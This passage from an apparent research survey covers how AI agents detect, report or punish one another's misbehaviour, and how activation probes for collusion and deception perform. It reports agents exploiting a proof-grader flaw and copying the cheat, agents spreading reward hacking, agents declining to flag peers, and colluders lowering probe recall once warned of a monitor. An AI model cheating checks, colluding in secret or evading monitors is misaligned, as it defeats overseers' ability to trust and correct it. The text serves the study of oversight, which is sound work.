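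The example is fragile because the programs compare text rather than behaviour. If one programmer adds a space or renames a variable, both programs play Low and each seller earns 1. Neural networks have the same problem, since two firms that train the same network from different random starting points will end up with different weights.

Proof-based programs avoid this by checking what the other program will do. One of them, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches for a proof of up to k characters that the other program will play High against it. It plays High if it finds one and Low otherwise. If the proof system proves only true statements, no program can undercut DupocBot by playing Low while DupocBot plays High.

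Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two DupocBots both play High if k is large enough, even though each needs a proof about the other before it will play High, which seems circular. They used a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Roughly, if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. If the statement "both programs play High" has a short enough proof, both programs will find the proof and play High, which makes the statement true. The formal system can establish this from the programs' code, so by the theorem it can also prove the statement. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) developed an earlier form of this approach.

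Finding a short proof about a large neural network is much harder, so another type of program simulates its opponent instead. With a small probability ε, it plays High immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that. The random stopping prevents two such programs from simulating each other forever. With ε at 0.1, a rival that always plays Low would earn 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 on average, less than the 3 it could earn if both played High. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that this method works even when the other program is hard to interpret, but doesn't work well with more than two players.

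Letting sellers read each other's programs poses a danger for regulators, because it may help the sellers collude. Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation between agents as a model of collusion, and vary how much information each program has about the other. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased how much cooperation an equilibrium could sustain. It also increased cooperation in simulations where the more successful programs became more common. Forcing a price cut might not expose such collusion, because each program responds to the other's code and may not respond to the other's past prices.

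An owner should disclose its policy to an auditor without making it readable to rivals. Zero-knowledge proofs help, but the type of commitment also matters. Sable commits to a model with a fingerprint that anyone with the weights can recompute, so two sellers using the same model would publish the same fingerprint. Each could then play High whenever the fingerprints match, and later proofs of inference would confirm that the other had used the committed model. FlashProve uses a hiding commitment, which should prevent this matching unless the sellers arrange it between themselves.

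## Detection by the other agents in the environment

Few agents can read one another's programs, but those that share an environment still learn a lot about each other. A seller notices when a rival undercuts it. An agent on a shared project reads its teammates' messages and builds on their results, so it may come across a fraud that a central observer would have to search for. Supporters of peer detection argue that these agents can report offenders, refuse to deal with them or penalise them, often before an operator knows of a problem.

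### Boycotting offenders

Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider agents that no authority can fine or reprogram. Their proposal relies on the agents that already obey the rules, which they assume make up at least 80% of the total. It has two parts:

1. A detector reads an agent's past actions, rewards or both, and classifies the agent as compliant or defective.
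2. Each compliant agent trains on a changed reward,

R′ = R − B × (average reward of the agents flagged as defective),

where R is the agent's own reward and B sets the strength of the boycott. If B is 1 and the detector has flagged one agent, taking an apple that this agent would otherwise have collected is worth two apples. The agents must be able to see how much the others collect.

The researchers tested the boycott in two simulations, each with four compliant agents and one offender collecting apples. In the first, the quota is three apples at a time, and the offender takes up to five. In the second, the offender is stronger than the others and ignores a rule of restraint, which requires agents to train on a reward that turns negative once they collect more than two apples in three steps. The table shows the average number of apples per agent in an episode.

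| Boycott strength (B) | Quota: offender | Quota: others | Restraint: offender | Restraint: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone complies | 984.7 | 984.7 | 887.2 | 796.2 |
| 0 | 1,063.3 | 976.0 | 1,110.0 | 795.5 |
| 0.5 | 1,013.9 | 963.8 | 1,045.0 | 791.2 |
| 1.0 | 891.7 | 949.5 | 969.0 | 777.8 |
| 1.5 | 871.7 | 948.6 | 869.6 | 762.2 |
| 2.0 | 818.0 | 909.9 | 859.6 | 703.1 |

Agents no longer gained from breaking the quota once the boycott's strength reached 1.0, or from breaking the rule of restraint once it reached 1.5. But the boycott also harms the agents that carry it out. At a strength of 2.0, the compliant agents in the second simulation collected 12% fewer apples than they did without a boycott. Each would do better to leave the boycotting to the others, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a strong boycott might reduce the number of agents that comply.

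In a third simulation, eight of ten agents always complied with the quota, and the other two could comply or break it. Without a boycott, each of the two collected more by breaking the quota, whatever the other did. With a boycott strength of 2, a lone offender collected 481 apples, compared with 728 if it complied. But when both broke the quota, each collected 678, only five fewer than if it had complied while the other broke it. The formula averages over all flagged agents, so with two offenders the boycotters have half as much reason to hold back each one.

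A simple count was enough to detect quota violations without error. The rule of restraint concerns how an agent was trained, so Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise offenders from their sequences of rewards. The network was highly accurate, and more so with longer sequences. They left open how detection errors would affect the boycott, but the third simulation allows a rough estimate. A lone offender gained 207 apples by breaking the quota, then lost 454 to the boycott. If an innocent agent would lose as much from a mistaken boycott, complying is the better choice only when the detector's recall exceeds its false alarm rate by at least 207/454, or about 46 percentage points. The boycott could therefore work even if the detector missed many offenders. False accusations weaken it because an agent that expects a boycott anyway has less to lose by offending.

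### Learning which actions do harm

A detector of this kind needs a written rule or labelled examples of offenders. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, instead have each agent learn which actions by others reduce its own reward. The agent trains a "defection predictor", a neural network that gives a probability to each action another agent could take. Training maximises the expected value of

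−r + β × entropy,

where r is the observing agent's reward, entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its probabilities, and β sets the importance of spreading them. Despite its name, the predictor doesn't forecast what the other agent will do. It gives the highest probabilities to the actions that would hurt the observer most. An action counts as defection if its probability is above 1/n, where n is the number of available actions.

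A perfectly trained predictor would give each action a probability proportional to exp(−r/β). In the High/Low game, a rival that charges Low cuts the earnings of a seller charging High from 3 to 0. With β at 1, the seller's predictor would give Low a probability of about 95% and flag it as defection. The price cut would benefit customers, and punishing it would help keep prices high. This definition therefore suits an operator who wants the agents to cooperate, but it could make collusion easier to enforce.

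After a defection, the observer may impose a fine, which is larger for more harmful actions and also reduces the observer's own reward. The observer punishes every defection at first, then less often if punishment fails to reduce defection. Tang and colleagues tested this method in four simulated games. In one, two agents earn a point for each coin they collect, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses two points. The pair earned 24.6 points with trained predictors and almost nothing with untrained ones. In a foraging game with 12 agents, the totals were 439 with trained predictors and 61 with untrained ones. These totals exclude the fines and the reward observers lost by imposing them.

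The comparison shows that the agents have to punish the right actions, but the researchers report no false alarm rate. They also set the fine in each game to offset what an agent could gain by defecting, and an operator may not know that amount. An agent can also outlast the punishment by continuing to defect. If it defects equally often in every period, the formula reduces its chance of being punished to about 10% after ten periods.

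### Rewards for silence

An agent can lose less by reporting an offender than by punishing it, but it may still have a reason to stay silent. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game*, study a team that earns a reward for every completed task, safe or not. Each task has several witnesses, and any of them can stop it by reporting it. When an agent reports an unsafe task, the whole team loses the reward, including that agent. To counter this, an auditor checks agents at random and fines those that stayed silent about unsafe tasks.

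Large enough fines make reporting the team's most profitable policy, but a team that has already learned to stay silent may never discover this. Suppose that all agents share one policy, that each task has four witnesses who decide independently, and that each stays silent with probability p. The team's expected reward from unsafe tasks is

J(p) = B × p⁴ − D × p,

where B is the total benefit of the tasks and D is the total expected cost of silence. If B is 1 and D is 1.5, complete silence earns −0.5 and universal reporting earns 0. But if each agent begins to report 1% of the time, the team loses about 4% of its tasks, worth 0.04, and saves only 0.015 in fines. A learning algorithm that improves the policy in small steps will therefore return to silence. More reporting raises the reward only once p is below about 0.72. To remove this trap, D would have to exceed 4, although any D above 1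 makes universal reporting better than silence.

One remedy is to give the witnesses of each task separate policies. If the fines are large enough, one group learns to report regardless of what the others do. Its reports stop some tasks, so the remaining groups have less to gain from staying silent. Casheekar and Tangirala tested this with small neural networks in games with 64 agents and 128 tasks. All the teams had learned to stay silent before the audits began. The table compares four arrangements with the same audit budget. A run counts as successful if the agents let through fewer than 1% of unsafe tasks and at least 90% of legitimate ones.

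| Arrangement | Unsafe tasks completed | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| One network, independent decisions | 99.99% | 0 of 48 |
| Several networks, agents assigned at random | 84.79% | 0 of 48 |
| Several networks, witnesses of a task kept apart | 51.20% | 9 of 48 |
| One network, one decision for the whole team | Under 0.01% | 48 of 48 |

The benefit of separating witnesses fell from 34 percentage points to about 5, with a confidence interval that included zero, when the researchers doubled the audit budget and designed the random groups' audits for those groups. A single decision for the whole team worked every time, but it would stop or complete all the tasks together, so it is no use when safe and unsafe tasks arrive at once.

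The experiment tests agents' willingness to report an offence more than their ability to recognise one. The agents meet the same eight situations repeatedly and learn from their rewards which ones to report. The auditor already knows which situations are unsafe and can check whether an agent stayed silent.

### The DeepMind case

Agents sometimes object to misbehaviour without any training or reward for doing so. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an example in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026). Kumari reports in *Can AI agents police each other?* (2026) that 100 agents running the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems. They wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. They could post on a public board, send private messages and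 study accepted proofs in a shared library. Once a proof was accepted, the problem was closed to all other agents.

The agents' instructions required genuine proofs and, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* (2026), warned that the system would detect any attempt to bypass verification and give it no credit. Only the automatic grader enforced this rule. The agents solved 37 problems legitimately in just under an hour. Then an agent stuck on a hard problem found a flaw in the grader. The system added that agent's fraudulent proof to the library, where others studied and copied the method, and agents also shared it in private messages. Within 27 minutes, they had claimed all 34 remaining problems.

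Nine per cent of the agents used the exploit readily, and another 5% joined in after first refusing. Some of the latter had seen others cheat without consequences and decided that the threat in their instructions was a bluff. Another 24% objected, and 62% never noticed.

One objector, prover-beta, found the fraud after losing a difficult problem and examining work in the library. It warned three other agents, filed bug reports and stopped working. Another, prover-rho, confirmed the flaw with its own test but declined to use it. It posted a public warning, filed a report and left the simulation. Other agents organised a boycott, asked the organisers to strip the cheats of credit and reopen the problems, or suggested better checks.

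None of this stopped the cheating. Nobody monitored the channel for complaints during the run, and the researchers read them only afterwards. The agents could not remove a fraudulent proof, block another agent or reopen a problem. But they had identified the flaw and proposed fixes in their reports, so an operator who had read them in time could have intervened. The Indian Express quotes the researchers' recommendation that operators give agents structured, monitored channels and adopt graduated sanctions (penalties that increase with the offence).

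A single case is enough to show that agents can detect and report cheating without being told to, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often they will. For that estimate, the run is closer to one observation than to 100, because the 100 agents ran the same model and read the same board, and one early warning could have prompted many of the objections. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, which makes a fluke less likely, but it gives the shares of agents that cheated and objected for only one run. At least one agent also suspected that the organisers had planted the problems to test for cheating, and agents may object more readily if they believe they are being watched.

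### Witnesses who copy the offence

An agent has to see an offence before it can report it, and seeing it may teach the agent how to commit it. In the DeepMind run, 14 of the 100 agents cheated and another 24 objected without cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this risk in 17 controlled experiments. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that only cheating code could pass, and their instructions forbade cheating. In teams with a shared record of past work, 4% of agents cheated when the record contained only honest work, and 94% did when it contained a cheat marked as accepted.

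Rejecting cheats did not stop all the agents that saw them from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record still cheated. Whether agents cheated also depended on the model. When Vaid showed an accepted cheat to 84 agents running Claude Opus 5.5, all of them followed the rule and reported the faulty test.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In networks of 256 agents, 12% cheated after three rounds when honest agents gave warnings, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. But warnings were much less effective against a cheat that had already passed the grader. In one experiment with teams, 82% of agents cheated after a warning if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it showed no verdict. A second warning reduced cheating further in another experiment, where 61 of 80 agents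 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A warning in the team's chat was effective, but a note placed above an honest agent's code in the record had almost no effect.

Vaid planted the honest agents in the networks and controlled whether they gave warnings, so the 12% figure shows what warnings can achieve but not how often agents would give them. The results still suggest that an operator should hide suspicious work as soon as a report arrives, because other agents may learn to copy work left on display, even with a warning attached.

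Other agents may recognise misbehaviour but protect the agent responsible. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) quotes Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who warns that oversight fails if a monitoring model won't flag a peer's failures. Some critics argue that the design of her team's experiment may explain the results better than any tendency of models to cooperate.

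### False accusations

Hiding work after a single report would let any agent interfere with its rivals. In a contest like DeepMind's, where the first accepted proof closes a problem, a dishonest agent could accuse the winner to get the problem reopened. An operator needs to check the disputed work before hiding it, or at least restore it quickly if the accusation is false.

Agents can also report too much when they aren't trying to harm a rival. In one of Casheekar and Tangirala's later tests, the agents started by reporting 5% of the time and faced four times the usual amount of auditing. They learned to stop nearly all unsafe tasks, but in all 96 runs with four witnesses per task, they also stopped nearly all legitimate work. All 96 runs with eight witnesses succeeded. The tests did not establish what caused the difference.

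Requiring several accusers before flagging an agent reduces false alarms if the accusers judge independently. Suppose each of 100 honest agents judges the other 99, with a 1% chance of wrongly accusing each one. Each agent then has a 63% chance of facing at least one accusation, but only about a 0.3% chance of facing five or more. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, however, so five accusations from them may be little stronger evidence than one. A high threshold also makes it harder to detect an offender whose conduct few agents have seen.

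### Plans that other agents cannot see

In most of these studies, the agents respond to something an offender has already done, such as submitting a fraudulent proof. Peers have no special access to a plan that an agent has neither acted on nor mentioned. In the High/Low game, policy C's rival would learn of the hidden trigger only when the order code arrived and C undercut the rival.

A rival is better placed to discover policy B's threat, because it can undercut B in the ordinary course of business and see the retaliation. But it would have little reason to tell a regulator, since it also profits from the high prices that the threat supports.

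Other agents can learn of a plan in advance if the offenders discuss it where others can read it, but they may not report it. In the Hugging Face incident, as Casheekar and Tangirala note, agents could read about the attack on a shared message board while others planned it. However, the evaluation organisation METR reviewed transcripts from the incident and found no agent in them that tried to alert humans.

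## Whether activation monitors find a decision or an instruction

Other agents can't report a plan that an offender keeps to itself. Activation monitors might detect such a plan, and they have scored very well in tests of secret collusion. But in most of those tests, all of the guilty agents and none of the innocent ones had been instructed to collude. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman argue that the monitors mostly detect this instruction, not an agent's decision to follow it.

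A monitor could output 1 if an agent's prompt contains an instruction to collude and 0 if it doesn't. In a test where every colluding agent received that instruction and no innocent agent did, this monitor would have an AUROC of 1.00, although its output doesn't depend on what any agent decided. If every innocent agent had also received the instruction and refused it, the monitor's AUROC would be 0.5.

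Rose and colleagues recognised that a probe might pick up differences between prompts, and they took precautions such as giving all four members of a committee the same final user prompt. But the colluders' system prompts still contain the instruction, and a language model's activations at the end of a response can depend on everything in its context. Their control probe doesn't rule out that the main probe detects the instruction, because none of the honest agents the control tried to separate had received it. They also discarded the 14 instructed committee runs that failed their checks for collusion, although agents that received the instruction and ignored it would have been the most informative innocent cases.

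Mohsin and Rahman distinguish between an agent's instruction, goal and decision. The instruction is text in the agent's prompt. The goal is the outcome the agent pursues, which may come from the instruction or from training. The decision is whether the agent acts on the goal, which they infer from its private messages and its vote. An agent can receive the instruction and decide against it, or have the goal without any instruction.

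### Agents that receive the instruction and refuse

The main task reuses the 50 committee scenarios from NARCBench. Between three and eight agents, all running Qwen3-14B, discuss a case in public for four rounds and then vote. One option is fair, and the other is the colluders' target. In a collusion run, one or more agents receive a private brief in one of the first three rounds, telling them to steer the committee towards the target without being noticed. If there are at least two colluders, they can also exchange private messages. Colluders succeeded in 412 of 1,000 attempts.

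The 1,900 innocent runs include 700 ordinary committees. The rest resemble collusion in some way:

- Refusers receive the same brief and the same invitation to talk in private, plus a note that they have decided not to take part.
- Honest coordinators also have a private brief and a private channel, but their task is to make sure that the committee examines the evidence properly.
- In other runs, agents argue for the target openly, because of a declared preference or a public message about costs.

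In another 900 runs, the agents received the collusion brief and a sentence telling them that the choice was theirs. The researchers counted 1,802 of these agents as joining the scheme and 560 as declining.

A second task replaces the committee with a board that reviews software changes. In each of its 36 scenarios, the code has a hidden flaw, such as a missing access check, and the colluders want the board to approve the code anyway. In both tasks, the researchers wrote every instruction in five wordings and tested each probe only on scenarios and wordings absent from its training data.

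The next table shows what a monitor could be responding to when it separates two groups of agents.

| Agents compared | What differs between them |
|---|---|
| Colluders and ordinary honest agents | Instruction, goal and decision |
| Colluders and refusers | Refusal note, goal and decision |
| Colluders and refusers, with the brief and private messages removed | Only what the agents wrote in public |
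| Free-choice agents that joined and that declined | Decision, and what the agents wrote as a result |

Earlier tests used only the comparison in the first row. None of the comparisons isolates the decision perfectly, so Mohsin and Rahman draw conclusions only where several comparisons give the same result.

### The published monitors on refusers

The researchers trained a probe on the new data using Rose and colleagues' method, but it failed to distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Its AUROC for distinguishing colluders from honest coordinators was only 0.60. The probe seems to have learned to detect whether an agent had received a secret brief.

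Errors in the labels can't explain this result. An automatic check found that agents in 23.8% of the refuser runs sided with the target, mostly in private. But even if all of those agents were mislabelled colluders, a perfect probe would still have an AUROC of about 0.88.

Mohsin and Rahman also tested AcMAS, which flags agents whose activations depart from a normal prototype. They rebuilt its detection step because its code was not public. Their version separated colluders from ordinary agents with an AUROC of 0.93, but from refusers with an AUROC of only 0.57. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, 76% of honest coordinators and 19% of ordinary agents.

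This is less damaging for AcMAS than for the collusion probe. Xu and colleagues designed AcMAS to find agents that an attacker has compromised, for instance with a misleading prompt. A refuser has received such a prompt, so an operator might want to know about it even though the agent resisted. The honest coordinators are a more serious problem, because the detector flagged most of them when nobody had attacked them.

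Ordinary honest agents are also easy to tell apart from colluders without access to the model. A simple classifier that used message length, speaking position, number of messages and committee size had an AUROC of 0.88 for colluders against ordinary agents, but 0.54 for colluders against refusers. A monitor's high score on colluders against ordinary agents is therefore weak evidence that it has found anything inside the model.

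### Removing the instruction

One remedy is to include refusers and the other innocent groups in the training data, as Mohsin and Rahman did. Before the vote, their new probe caught 86% of collusion attempts at a 1% false alarm rate, while a probe trained with the published recipe caught 6%. The new probe also separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00.

But a refuser's prompt contains a note that a colluder's doesn't, so a probe could separate them without any information about how they behave. The researchers therefore removed the brief and all the private messages, including the note, and ran the same public messages through the model again. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It also fell in the three replication attempts, from 1.00 to 0.75 on code review, 0.77 with Qwen3-32B and 0.80 with Mistral-Small-24B. The researchers had decided beforehand that a score of 0.75 or lower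 would count as a replication, so code review qualified and the two other models narrowly missed.

The fall in the probe's score shows that the probe depended on the removed text, but not how. Both groups had the brief, so the probe could not have separated them by the brief alone. It may have responded to the words of the refusal note, or to a change the note caused in the model, such as dropping the goal. Removing the text removes both. It also gives the probe inputs unlike its training data, which could lower its score for unrelated reasons.

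Comparing runs that share the same prompt avoids this difficulty. In some collusion runs, the instructed agents made no private deal and did not vote for the target. The probe still flagged 59% of these runs, compared with 90% of the runs in which the agents acted on the instruction and 5% of the refuser runs. Acting on the instruction made an alarm more likely, but the probe usually raised one even when the agents neither acted on the instruction nor explicitly refused it.

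Free-choice agents gave a similar result. The probe ranked those that joined above those that declined with an AUROC of 0.86, so the decision did affect its score. But agents that declined still averaged about 2.2 standard deviations above a normal message, compared with 4.9 for those that joined.

### A probe trained on choices

Mohsin and Rahman then trained another probe on only the free-choice agents. These agents all had the same brief, so the probe could not tell them apart by detecting the brief. In the main version, an agent counted as a joiner only if it both agreed in private and voted for the target. The table compares the AUROCs of this probe and the one trained with refusers.

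| Comparison | Trained with refusers | Trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, full context | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, brief and private messages removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Colluders and honest coordinators, brief and private messages removed | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Free-choice agents that joined and that declined | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The researchers conclude that the activations contain the decision as well as the instruction. The 0.98 is good evidence of this, but a joiner's private agreement to collude is part of its context when it writes its public messages. The probe may therefore respond to that agreement, just as the other probe may respond to the refusal note. The most common false alarms came from honest coordinators, which also agree with their partners in private. With the private messages removed, the agents differ only in what they wrote in public,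 and some of the remaining 0.73 could come from words any reader can see.

The probe is still a weak monitor. At a 1% false alarm rate, it initially caught only 19% of committee attempts. Adding innocent runs without a collusion brief to its training data raised this to 30%, and adding agents that could choose whether to coordinate honestly raised it to 45%. The researchers call these improved versions exploratory. Adding more examples of joining raised recall only from 10% with 160 joiners to 14% with all 674 that met the strict definition, which suggests that a larger data set of the same kind would not solve the problem.

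### A goal trained into the weights

If the probes responded only to the text of an instruction, they would miss an agent that acquired the goal in training. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by fine-tuning the model, or training it further on a small set of examples. They trained one version on replies from colluders that had acted on their brief, with the brief deleted from the prompts, and a control version in the same way on replies from honest coordinators. They then ran both versions on ten new scenarios with identical, honest prompts.

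In a pilot, agents with the implanted goal voted for the target 96% of the time, while the control version and the original model never did. Both probes detected the difference, although they were trained only on agents with written instructions. The probe trained with refusers had an AUROC of 0.995 against the control version, and the probe trained on free choices had 0.93.

The agents' public messages revealed some of this, since a classifier that counted words in them reached 0.81. The researchers therefore repeated the test on 474 messages written before any colluder had argued for the target in public. The AUROCs were still 0.99 and 0.89. They then excluded messages written after an agent had argued for the target in private, which left 133. The first probe still scored 0.97, but the free-choice probe fell to 0.67, and its confidence interval included chance.

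The probes ranked runs well but did not work well as alarms. At the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate in the earlier tests, the first probe flagged every run with the implanted goal, but also 21% of runs with the control version and 28% with the original model. The free-choice probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the implanted runs.

These results complicate the claim that the monitors detect an instruction. Mohsin and Rahman suggest, though they have not tested this directly, that the probes mostly respond to an active collusive goal that the agent has not refused, wherever it came from. This would explain why instructed agents that never acted still triggered the monitors, and why removing the brief made colluders and refusers look alike. The model that learned from colluders' replies may also have picked up something else from them, such as their style of argument,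 and the probe could be responding to that. The researchers point to a 2025 study by Boxo and colleagues, in which probes trained on general examples performed close to chance on behaviour that training had put into a model's weights.

An intervention gives this interpretation some further support. Erasing the probe's direction from the colluders' activations reduced the success rate of collusion from 41% to 26%, whereas the rate was 43% after erasing a random direction. Adding the probe's direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude. The model apparently uses this information when it colludes, but it is not enough to cause collusion.

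### The same problem in single models

Some common methods for training deception probes label each example by the instruction the model was given. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan et al., 2026) describes one such method. The researchers feed a model the same factual statement after an honest or a dishonest system prompt, and train the probe to predict which prompt preceded it. They leave out the last five tokens of the statement so that the probe can't simply learn whether the statement is true. They intend the probe to learn how the prompt shapes the model's intention, but the label records only which prompt the model received.

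*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how well such a label matches actual lying. If a model lies at a rate of d₁ under the honest instruction and d₂ under the deceptive one, and both are equally common, the label is correct in a share

½ × [(1 − d₁) + d₂]

of cases. A model that never lies under the first instruction and always lies under the second gives a match of 1, so no test on those data could show whether a probe detects lying or the instruction. If the rates were 10% and 60%, the match would be 0.75, and the two explanations would make different predictions. In the game used in that study, instruction-trained probes did not consistently rank the model's actual lies above its honest answers.

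Kumar's *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) similarly concludes that its probes detected that a model had been given a deceptive prompt, whether or not it went on to deceive. Kumar suggests that such probes could still monitor intent, because they can flag a deceptive instruction even when the model's answer is correct.

Other studies look for cases in which the model itself chooses to deceive. Luikham's *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trains probes on spontaneous and instructed deception and tests each probe on the other kind. It also finds that the ability to detect deception from activations does not always come with the ability to control it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines this gap in models instructed to answer truthfully or falsely.

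*Telling FIBS* includes a test similar to the free-choice runs. The researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question ten times and keep the question only if the answer never changes. They then add a hint that favours a different answer, and sample up to 16 replies to find one that keeps the original answer and one that abandons it. Both replies are given with the hint present, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting the hint. This produced 197 to 601 questions per model. The study concludes that probes can catch deception that the model doesn't put into words. However, a changed answer may not always be a lie, because the hint might also persuade the model.

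### Votes and public messages

Mohsin and Rahman found two more ways in which a test can exaggerate a monitor's advantage. The first is to score a run after the vote. In their benchmark, collusion counts as successful only if every colluder votes for the target, so the votes almost reveal the label. A rule that flags any committee with a vote for the target had an AUROC of 0.99, but it detected nothing when applied before the vote. The scores of language models that judged the transcripts fell from 0.97 to 0.67 when they had to decide before the vote.

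The researchers say that NARCBench has this fault in its committee runs. Rose and colleagues say in one place that they average the activations over three rounds of discussion before the vote, and in another that they take them at the final recommendation, which contains the vote. The criticism applies fully only to the second procedure. In either case, they kept only the collusion runs in which both colluders voted for the target, so their committee scores don't cover failed attempts.

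The second fault concerns comparisons between probes and monitors that read text. In 57% of committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote, so a monitor looking for such arguments had nothing to find. Mohsin and Rahman measured this limit by having a language model label which option each message supported, then training a classifier on every member's position in every round. The labels matched the majority view of three people on 97% of 60 sampled messages. The classifier caught 5% of all attempts at a 1% false alarm rate, but none of these silent attempts. The probe trained with refusers caught 86% of all attempts and 77% of the silent ones.

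The researchers treat this classifier as an upper bound on what the public record can reveal, but it only bounds what the agents' stated positions can reveal. In the same setting, a classifier based on word counts caught 20% of attempts, and the better of two language-model judges caught 25%. Tone and phrasing must therefore carry some evidence that the positions don't. The criticism still holds in a weaker form, because much of the probe's lead comes from information that the text monitors never receive, and that part of the lead doesn't show that they analyse text poorly. The silent attempts also matter less than their number suggests, because they usually failed and made up only 19% of successful attempts.

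### When the prompts are reworded

An operator usually sets a monitor's threshold using innocent runs. Mohsin and Rahman do this with split conformal calibration, which keeps the false alarm rate at or below a chosen target. With 999 innocent runs and a target of 1%, the operator sorts the runs' scores and sets the threshold at the 990th lowest. If a new innocent run comes from the same distribution as those 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible places in the order, so it has at most a 1% chance of landing above the threshold.

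The monitor's stated rate holds only if new runs resemble the ones used for calibration. When the researchers changed the wording of the prompts, honest agents with a private brief scored higher, and the rate no longer held. One would expect this from a probe that responds strongly to the text of a brief. Setting the threshold on runs with wording that the probe had not seen in training mostly solved the problem. The actual rate was then 1.0% for a target of 1%, and 5.6% for a target of 5%.

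A change of task caused a similar error. When the monitor's threshold was set for 1% false alarms on one task, its false alarm rate on the other was 2.5% to 4.0%, although it still ranked guilty runs above innocent ones almost perfectly. An operator can correct this with innocent runs from the new task, without examples of collusion, but someone has to be confident that those runs are innocent.

### What an alarm about an instruction is worth

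An operator that writes every prompt can read them and has little use for a probe that detects what they contain. The probe is more useful when the instruction reaches the agent some other way, such as through a web page or a message from a hacked partner. Changes of wording also affect it less than they affect a simple text filter. At a 1% false alarm rate, the probe trained with refusers caught 86% of committee attempts, compared with 49% for a classifier that counted words in the agents' prompts and private messages.

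The operator's response should depend on what the alarm means. If it shows only that an agent has received a harmful instruction, the operator should inspect the agent's inputs to find the source, because removing the agent could punish one that refused. In the DeepMind case, some agents studied the fraudulent proofs closely to report them, and a monitor that responds to exposure might have flagged these agents along with the ones that cheated.

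Mohsin and Rahman tested monitors from two research teams, and neither team has responded to their criticism in its paper. Xu and colleagues published months before Mohsin and Rahman did. Rose and colleagues don't cite the criticism, but they acknowledge that their probes could be classifying prompts, and they offer their tests on uninstructed collusion partly as a control for this. Those tests are only a partial defence, because the deception scores did no better than chance on Verdict.

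Mohsin and Rahman had no more success with uninstructed collusion. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.50 on published runs from the study that designed the Verdict environment. A classifier that counted words reached 0.89, because the agents in those runs discussed their collusion openly. In Rose and colleagues' version, agents almost never stated such reasoning, so the same classifier might have done much worse there.

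The case against the monitors rests mainly on one recent preprint. Its agents ran on compressed open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, and one person wrote all the scenarios and wordings for both simulated tasks. Larger models might represent their decisions more clearly, or might be harder to read. But the monitors' failure on agents that refused the instruction doesn't depend on the exact figures carrying over to other models. Anyone who claims that a monitor detects an agent's decision can run the same check by giving some agents the instruction, letting them refuse, and counting how many the monitor flags.

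## Whether detectors hold up when agents adapt and alarms must be rare

In most experiments on activation monitors, the agents' prompts didn't mention the monitor, and no training had rewarded the agents for evading it. The results may therefore be weak evidence of how monitors perform on agents that know of a detector or have trained against it.

Detectors may hold up when agents adapt, because an agent may be unable to remove the evidence of a harmful plan without giving up part of the plan. This was usually true of the attackers trained against Kazari and colleagues' detectors. But the argument is strongest when the detector measures the harmful act itself. A probe measures something that accompanied misbehaviour in its training data, so an agent might stop producing that signal and keep misbehaving.

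Even if agents don't adapt, an operator needs a low false alarm rate. One false alarm in 100 runs looks good on a benchmark with a few hundred runs, but it may be far too many for a system with millions of runs.

### Telling agents about the probe

In *You Can't Escape Your Own Activations*, Das, Ponde and colleagues (2026) warned colluding agents that a probe was monitoring them. According to Rose and colleagues' summary, probes from the committee task still ranked suspects almost as well as before, but recall at a fixed threshold could drop sharply.

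Mohsin and Rahman ran a similar test in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* They told every agent, honest or not, that a monitor was reading its messages and internal state, but left the probe and its threshold unchanged. Recall fell from 87% to 71%. When they also told the colluders to try to evade the monitor, recall fell to 55%. False alarms almost disappeared, because honest agents' scores had fallen too.

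A simple model reproduces this pattern. Suppose the scores of honest and guilty agents follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold gives a false alarm rate of 1% and a recall of 87%. If a warning lowers every score by 1, recall drops to 55% and the false alarm rate to about 0.04%. The detector still ranks agents equally well, with an AUROC of 0.99, because the gap between the two groups' scores is unchanged, but the threshold is now too high.

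In Mohsin and Rahman's test, resetting the threshold recovered much of the lost recall. To reset it, an operator needs innocent runs by agents that know about the monitor, and has to know which agents these are. If the operator in the model lowers the threshold by 1 and applies it to agents that don't know about the monitor, about 9% of the honest ones will set off an alarm.

A warning that lowered only the guilty agents' scores would be more serious, because the two groups' scores would overlap more and a new threshold could not fully restore the detector's performance. These experiments don't rule that out for agents trained to evade the probe. The colluders tried to evade it only because their prompts told them to, and Mohsin and Rahman leave tests of such training to future work.

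### When agents recognise a test

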